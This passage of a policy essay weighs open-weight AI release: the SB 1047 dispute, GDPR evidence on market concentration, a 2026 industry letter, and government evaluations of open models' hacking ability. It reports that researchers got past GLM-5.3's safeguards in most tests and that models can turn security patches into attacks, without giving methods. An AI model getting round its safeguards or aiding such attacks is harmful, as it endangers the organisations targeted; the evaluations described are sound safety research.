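The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's limit of 3×10^25 operations. That limit applied to fine-tuning an existing model, and the three models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, exceeded it only if one counted all of their original training. The limit for original training was 10^26 operations, which Wiener said no publicly released model had reached.

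On criminal penalties, the firm had a stronger case than Y Combinator, which said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie. The firm largely conceded this but argued that officers would still be afraid to swear to something as uncertain as catastrophic risk, and that lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. The final bill dropped the perjury clause and required only a signed statement of compliance.

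Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about liability. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whereas his bill let only the attorney general sue. The firm replied that software contracts often block negligence claims and that the bill added audits, fines and shutdown orders. The contract rule it cited concerns purely economic losses, so it would not stop an injured third party from suing. But the firm was right that the bill created new liability. Wiener's July letter said the state could sue only after a catastrophe, while his earlier letter, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), said the state could also act against an imminent threat.

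Wiener said developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The firm read the draft differently because the words "controlled by a developer" applied to modified copies but not to the original model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied them to both, which settled the matter as Wiener had intended.

The dispute over open models was not settled as clearly. Wiener offered an advisory council and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the rules. The firm said these offered no protection and feared that the council's guidelines would become extra duties for open developers. After the August amendments, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, still argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the bill made developers responsible for what other people did to their models. He added that the yearly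 compliance statement would force open developers to state in writing that their models were less secure than closed ones.

Ramaswamy and Perault still cite the bill as a threat to open source, but they make one of its duties sound stricter than it was. They quote the requirement to "take reasonable care to ensure" that a model's actions could be traced to it, but leave out the next words, "to the extent reasonably possible".

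### Who answers for a $2 million adaptation

Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A startup spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune the model for testing network security. A criminal then uses the startup's version to attack a water system and causes $600 million in damage.

The final bill put its duties on the "developer" of a covered model. The startup would become a developer by fine-tuning only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $2 million buys 2×10^24, which is one-fifteenth of the threshold. Cheaper computing would not change the result, because the startup would still have spent less than $10 million. The startup would need no safety protocol, audit or compliance statement, although the water company could still sue it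 under ordinary law.

Before training the model, the original company had to write a testing procedure that covered the risks of later modifications. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its derivatives from enabling a critical harm. If it failed to do so and its release materially enabled the attack, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to $15 million (10 percent of the training cost).

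The definition of a derivative includes copies fine-tuned below the 3×10^25 limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the $2 million version and most other copies people would make. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, and the startup could not safely rely on it, because the definition also includes copies "combined with other software", which could describe its finished product.

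The company also could not have used its license to make the startup pay. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), whose full text is in AGORA, voids any contract that shifts this liability to someone in exchange for using the model. The company would have earned nothing from the startup's use of the free weights but kept the legal risk. It could have reduced that risk by keeping the weights private and selling access through its own servers, where it could watch for attacks.

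The startup would then have to pay for each use or find another model. This would have been the bill's main effect on startups, and an exemption for small companies would not have prevented it. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research finding that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. But the bill did not regulate cheaper open models, and a startup could also have used a model from a Chinese developer that California would have had trouble suing. The size of the effect would have depended on how many American companies wanted to release models above the threshold and how much better those models were than the free alternatives.

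### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Economists' best evidence on whether technology regulation entrenches large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and traffic measurement. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent soon after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

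Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps entering fell by half.

Venture investment also fell. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in Europe and the United States before and after GDPR. Europe had 17.6 percent fewer deals each week than the comparison predicted, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The method assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, so an unrelated American boom would exaggerate the estimated effect.

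These results support Sinofsky's general point that compliance can hurt small companies more than large ones, but they apply less well to the AI laws he and the firm have opposed. GDPR covers companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data, with only limited relief for small ones. A two-person app company had to meet most of the same requirements as Google. SB 1047 would have exempted that company, and SB 53 does exempt it.

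Part of the GDPR evidence does apply to AI regulation. Websites dropped small suppliers partly to protect themselves, and a bank choosing an AI product might likewise prefer a large company with a published safety framework, even if the law exempts smaller ones. Exemptions can also discourage small companies from growing. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that French companies cluster just below 50 employees, because many labor rules start to apply at 50. SB 53's main threshold of $500 million in revenue is too high to affect most startups in this way.

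SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too recently for a study like those on GDPR. Its design suggests a small effect. A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish only a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly analysis.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The law exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. The law therefore did not stop a European company from releasing a large open model, although Mistral might have released it sooner or more cheaply without the law.

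The firm's 2024 letter used Europe as a warning because Apple and Meta were withholding AI products there. Apple cited concerns about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law aimed at the largest technology companies. Its decision is evidence that regulation can delay products, but not that AI safety rules protect incumbents.

### Whether legal risk has held back American open models

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, said in the January 2026 podcast that uncertainty about future rules was keeping American companies from releasing strong open models. He said another investor had just withdrawn an offer to a startup for this reason, which would probably kill the company. He also said engineers regularly ask about regulation when he recruits them. This is firsthand testimony, but it comes from an interested party who did not name the startup.

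Casado conceded that regulation was not the whole explanation and offered two others. He said the leader in a technology usually keeps its product closed, while the runner-up gives its own away to catch up. That would explain why Chinese companies release more open models even if the law were the same everywhere. He also said American companies fear copyright suits over their training data. Copyright is existing law, so leaving AI to existing law would not remove that fear.

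The April paper states as fact that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. Three months earlier, Casado had given the same figure as his impression of the startups that pitch to him. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that Chinese models are popular, not why.

The timing also counts against legal risk as the main cause. By the paper's own account, the political mood turned in favor of open models in 2024 and 2025, yet China was still ahead in 2026. The effects of legal risk could last for years, since companies plan large models long before releasing them. But American companies that sell access to their best models have a simpler reason to keep the weights private, since a free copy would compete with their own product. Some American companies do release weights. Amazon, which earns money by renting out computers, released its open-weight model Ergo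 in December 2026, according to The Rundown AI.

### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot's Kimi K3 tested the claim that incumbents want to suppress open models. The 2024 op-ed predicted that large companies would praise open source in public, knowing that regulation would stop any open model that became a competitive threat. K3 was such a threat, and in July 2026 there were reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official called the reports "baseless speculation".

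Startups responded first. Nearly 200 of them, in a new group called the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Weber and Renbarger call the group the Little Tech Alliance and put its membership above 200. One member, Suhail Doshi of Particle, said that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the rest would have to buy from Anthropic. Doshi was guessing, but he described the same problem as the SB 1047 example, in which a rule aimed at someone else takes away a startup's free model.

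The industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed on July 24. Microsoft published it and, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, also organized it. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

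In 2024 the op-ed quoted executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. All three companies have now opposed restrictions just when the op-ed's theory implies they should have welcomed them. The broad claim that incumbents want to suppress open models is therefore wrong, or at least out of date.

OpenAI had a less obvious reason to sign than Nvidia or Microsoft. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that the spread of open models could squeeze OpenAI's profit margins just as it prepares to go public. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models companies can sell. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own models.

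A narrower version of the claim has better support. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models, had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. Shortly before OpenAI signed, Ball, by then one of its policy leaders, wrote that he expected the government to avoid a ban and instead create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that used Chinese models. He suggested that agencies could do this by issuing informal guidance that spread fear and doubt. Such guidance would create the kind of uncertainty that Casado says kills startups. Weber and Renbarger were unsure whether Ball was predicting this approach or recommending it.

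Even Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, opposes a ban. Forlini reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective. But he rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

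## The case for restricting open release

Sinofsky and Andreessen Horowitz would let developers publish models freely and punish the people who misuse them. Supporters of restrictions reply that this works only when someone can fix a mistake after discovering it, and that nobody can fix or recall a model once its weights are public.

### A release nobody can undo

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, and that users can remove its existing safeguards.

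Sinofsky's best historical example, Microsoft, does not fit open-weight models well. Microsoft could learn from security failures because it could send patches to its customers, who had good reason to install them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. If lawmakers wait for a problem to appear before passing a rule, as Sinofsky recommends, attackers will already have the dangerous model.

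Publishing a dangerous model is also harder to undo than withholding a harmless one. A developer can release a withheld model a year later, and users lose a year's benefit, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to wait when a model's abilities are uncertain, though it doesn't establish how long to wait, and it matters little if the model couldn't do much damage.

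Defenders of open models see the same permanence as a benefit. AISI acknowledges that users can build on an open model without worrying that its provider will change or retire it. A market with only a few closed suppliers would be exposed to more shutdowns like Anthropic's in June 2026. This is a strong argument for having good open models but a weaker one for publishing the most capable, because a hospital that wants a model nobody can switch off could use one that lacks the ability to hack a bank. In practice, useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate, since a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it.

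### Who pays for misuse

Punishment deters people who fear the police and have something to lose. It may not deter a hacking group whose government will not extradite its members, or someone planning a mass killing who expects to die. It also does little for the victims. The criminal in the water-system example could not pay $600 million, so the victims would bear the loss unless the law held the developer liable.

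Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million from publishing a model, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will use it to do $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. Giving security firms early access would cost the developer $5 million and halve the chance of disaster. That would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, but the developer has a financial reason to spend the money only if it is liable for misuse.

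Defenders reply that most of the benefits of an open model also go to outsiders. If users of the free model gain $300 million, the release is worth making even without the precaution. Yet a developer that had to pay for all the harm would still face $50 million in expected damages after taking the precaution. That is more than it earns, so it would keep the weights private. A rule of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, avoids this because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing and could still publish. But courts would have to decide what care is reasonable for a technology with few precedents, and a cautious developer might not want to be the test case.

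Liability also fails to deter developers that cannot pay the damages. A startup with $300 million in assets can lose only that much, so a 1 percent chance of ruin is an expected loss of $3 million, less than the precaution would cost. A developer in China may expect never to pay an American judgment. Some supporters of restrictions therefore want safety checks before release instead of lawsuits afterward.

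### Five kinds of restriction

Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on all open weights, which would be the broadest restriction. In Anthropic's late July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this fear because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more of this second risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them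 would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He asks the United States to take three other measures: stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The testing requirement would apply only to models capable enough to be dangerous, which makes it much narrower than a ban.

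The testing proposal leaves open what happens when a model fails. A test can protect people only if a model can fail it, but a rule that blocks the release of a failed model amounts to prior approval, which Sinofsky and the firm reject. The same test could also affect open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model could pass by showing that its safeguards work, while the developer of an open model would have to show that the model is safe without them.

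A staged release delays the weights while selected people test the model or use it to repair software. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. A developer can still decide not to publish the weights during a delay, but two weeks is a short time to repair much software.

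SB 1047 would have imposed liability without requiring prior approval. The fifth kind of restriction covers only Chinese models. It applies mainly to the businesses and agencies that use them, and it addresses a different worry, dependence on a rival country.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

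The chairs found that large American companies rely on Chinese models for everyday work, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

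Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairs put Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. Andreessen Horowitz cites 80 percent for developers who build with open tools, but the two figures measure different things. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a company may download a model and never use it, or download it once and run it for millions of customers.

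Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, outlines the chairs' 12 recommendations. They include the ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that the federal ban would allow narrow waivers.

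The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, and no developer can switch off a copy that runs on someone else's servers. The chairs' argument about hidden defects is better. Bot Mutiny says they cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics.

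The proposals do little about misuse, since criminals do not follow federal purchasing rules. They also offer little support to people who want fewer open models. The first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, which is close to what Andreessen Horowitz has asked for.

### How much danger open models add

NTIA judged open models in 2024 by their marginal risk. For example, a criminal who wants to break into a company's network could already use published hacking tools, an older open model or a stolen account on a closed one, so only the extra harm that a new model allows counts against its release. When Sinofsky wrote in 2023 that inferior models and the internet could already do everything officials feared, he was in effect arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero.

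The test can mislead when developers release many models in a row. Each may be only slightly more capable than the last, but together they can add a lot. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a June report on Chinese models that officials should consider a model's absolute capabilities as well as how far it trails its rivals.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave both kinds of model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that normally take ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven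 months before it. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so they may be somewhat better than these results suggest. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run code from web pages. The best American models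 gained the most dangerous kind of control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers had switched off safeguards on the closed American models to measure what they could do, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could get from them.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build complete attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

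The House chairs' conclusion that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity is too strong as a general statement. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cyber ability by Epoch AI, a research group. The estimates differ partly because Fasano and colleagues looked at one skill, building complete attacks, while the index combines several tests. For AI in general, AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

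AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to repair software with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Some attacks leave defenders much less time. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a widely used browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the update.

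The most capable models are also still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test by December 1, 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download one that good between April and July 2027, though AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change.

Amodei is more worried about biology. He thinks a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. AISI has found that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but that finding covers AI models in general and does not measure what open release adds. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Compared with the cyber argument for restriction, the biological one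 depends less on measurement and more on how much worse the outcome could be.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers were using automated hacking software, designed for testing a company's own defenses, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illicitly resell access to hosted models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC said the weaknesses were not new, and that the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

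Defenders of open models can point out that the attackers exploited old flaws that ordinary security practice would have fixed. This fits Sinofsky's August essay on computer security. Some attackers also used resold access, so they did not need open weights.

Supporters of restriction can reply that speed and cost are part of marginal risk. At the prices AISI lists, $1,000 pays for about 11 full attempts on its simulated network with the closed model Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 and 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far as the other two, but a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly defended companies needs only a few successes. The House chairs cite a case in South Korea in which an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days. According to the press reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

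The NCSC's finding is the best evidence supporters of restriction have that open models already contribute to real attacks. It does not show how much they add, because the agency did not say what share of the attacks used open models or how many would have happened without them.

The July industry letter also claims that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders need models that will handle dangerous material, as Hugging Face discovered after its break-in, and even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. But having the same model does not make the two sides equal. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker can let a model try many things and ignore the failures, while a hospital cannot let one make untested changes to its live systems.

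Restricted access can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. But Anthropic chose the partners, and organizations outside the program had to wait.

### Foreign weights and American law

The most practical objection to an American limit on open release is that attackers would download a Chinese model instead. This is a strong argument against restricting American models that are no better than the Chinese ones already available, because the rule would burden American developers and their customers and take almost nothing away from attackers.

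The argument is much weaker for the best American models, which are months ahead of anything people can download. If their developers published the weights, attackers would gain abilities that no foreign company gives away. A limit on those models would help until foreign developers catch up, and for longer if those developers stop publishing their weights.

The case for restricting open release depends partly on what the Chinese government allows. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights and evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It may be stricter with later models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which companies can freely release basic models, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay inside China.

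Such a system would give the United States a possible partner for the worldwide testing that Amodei wants, but both governments would need tests that work. CNAS (2026) warned in July that officials without reliable measures of danger may set the limit in the wrong place, and that an open model they permit spreads everywhere. Stricter Chinese rules would also hurt American startups that build on Chinese models. They could keep the copies they have, but would need another supplier for newer models.
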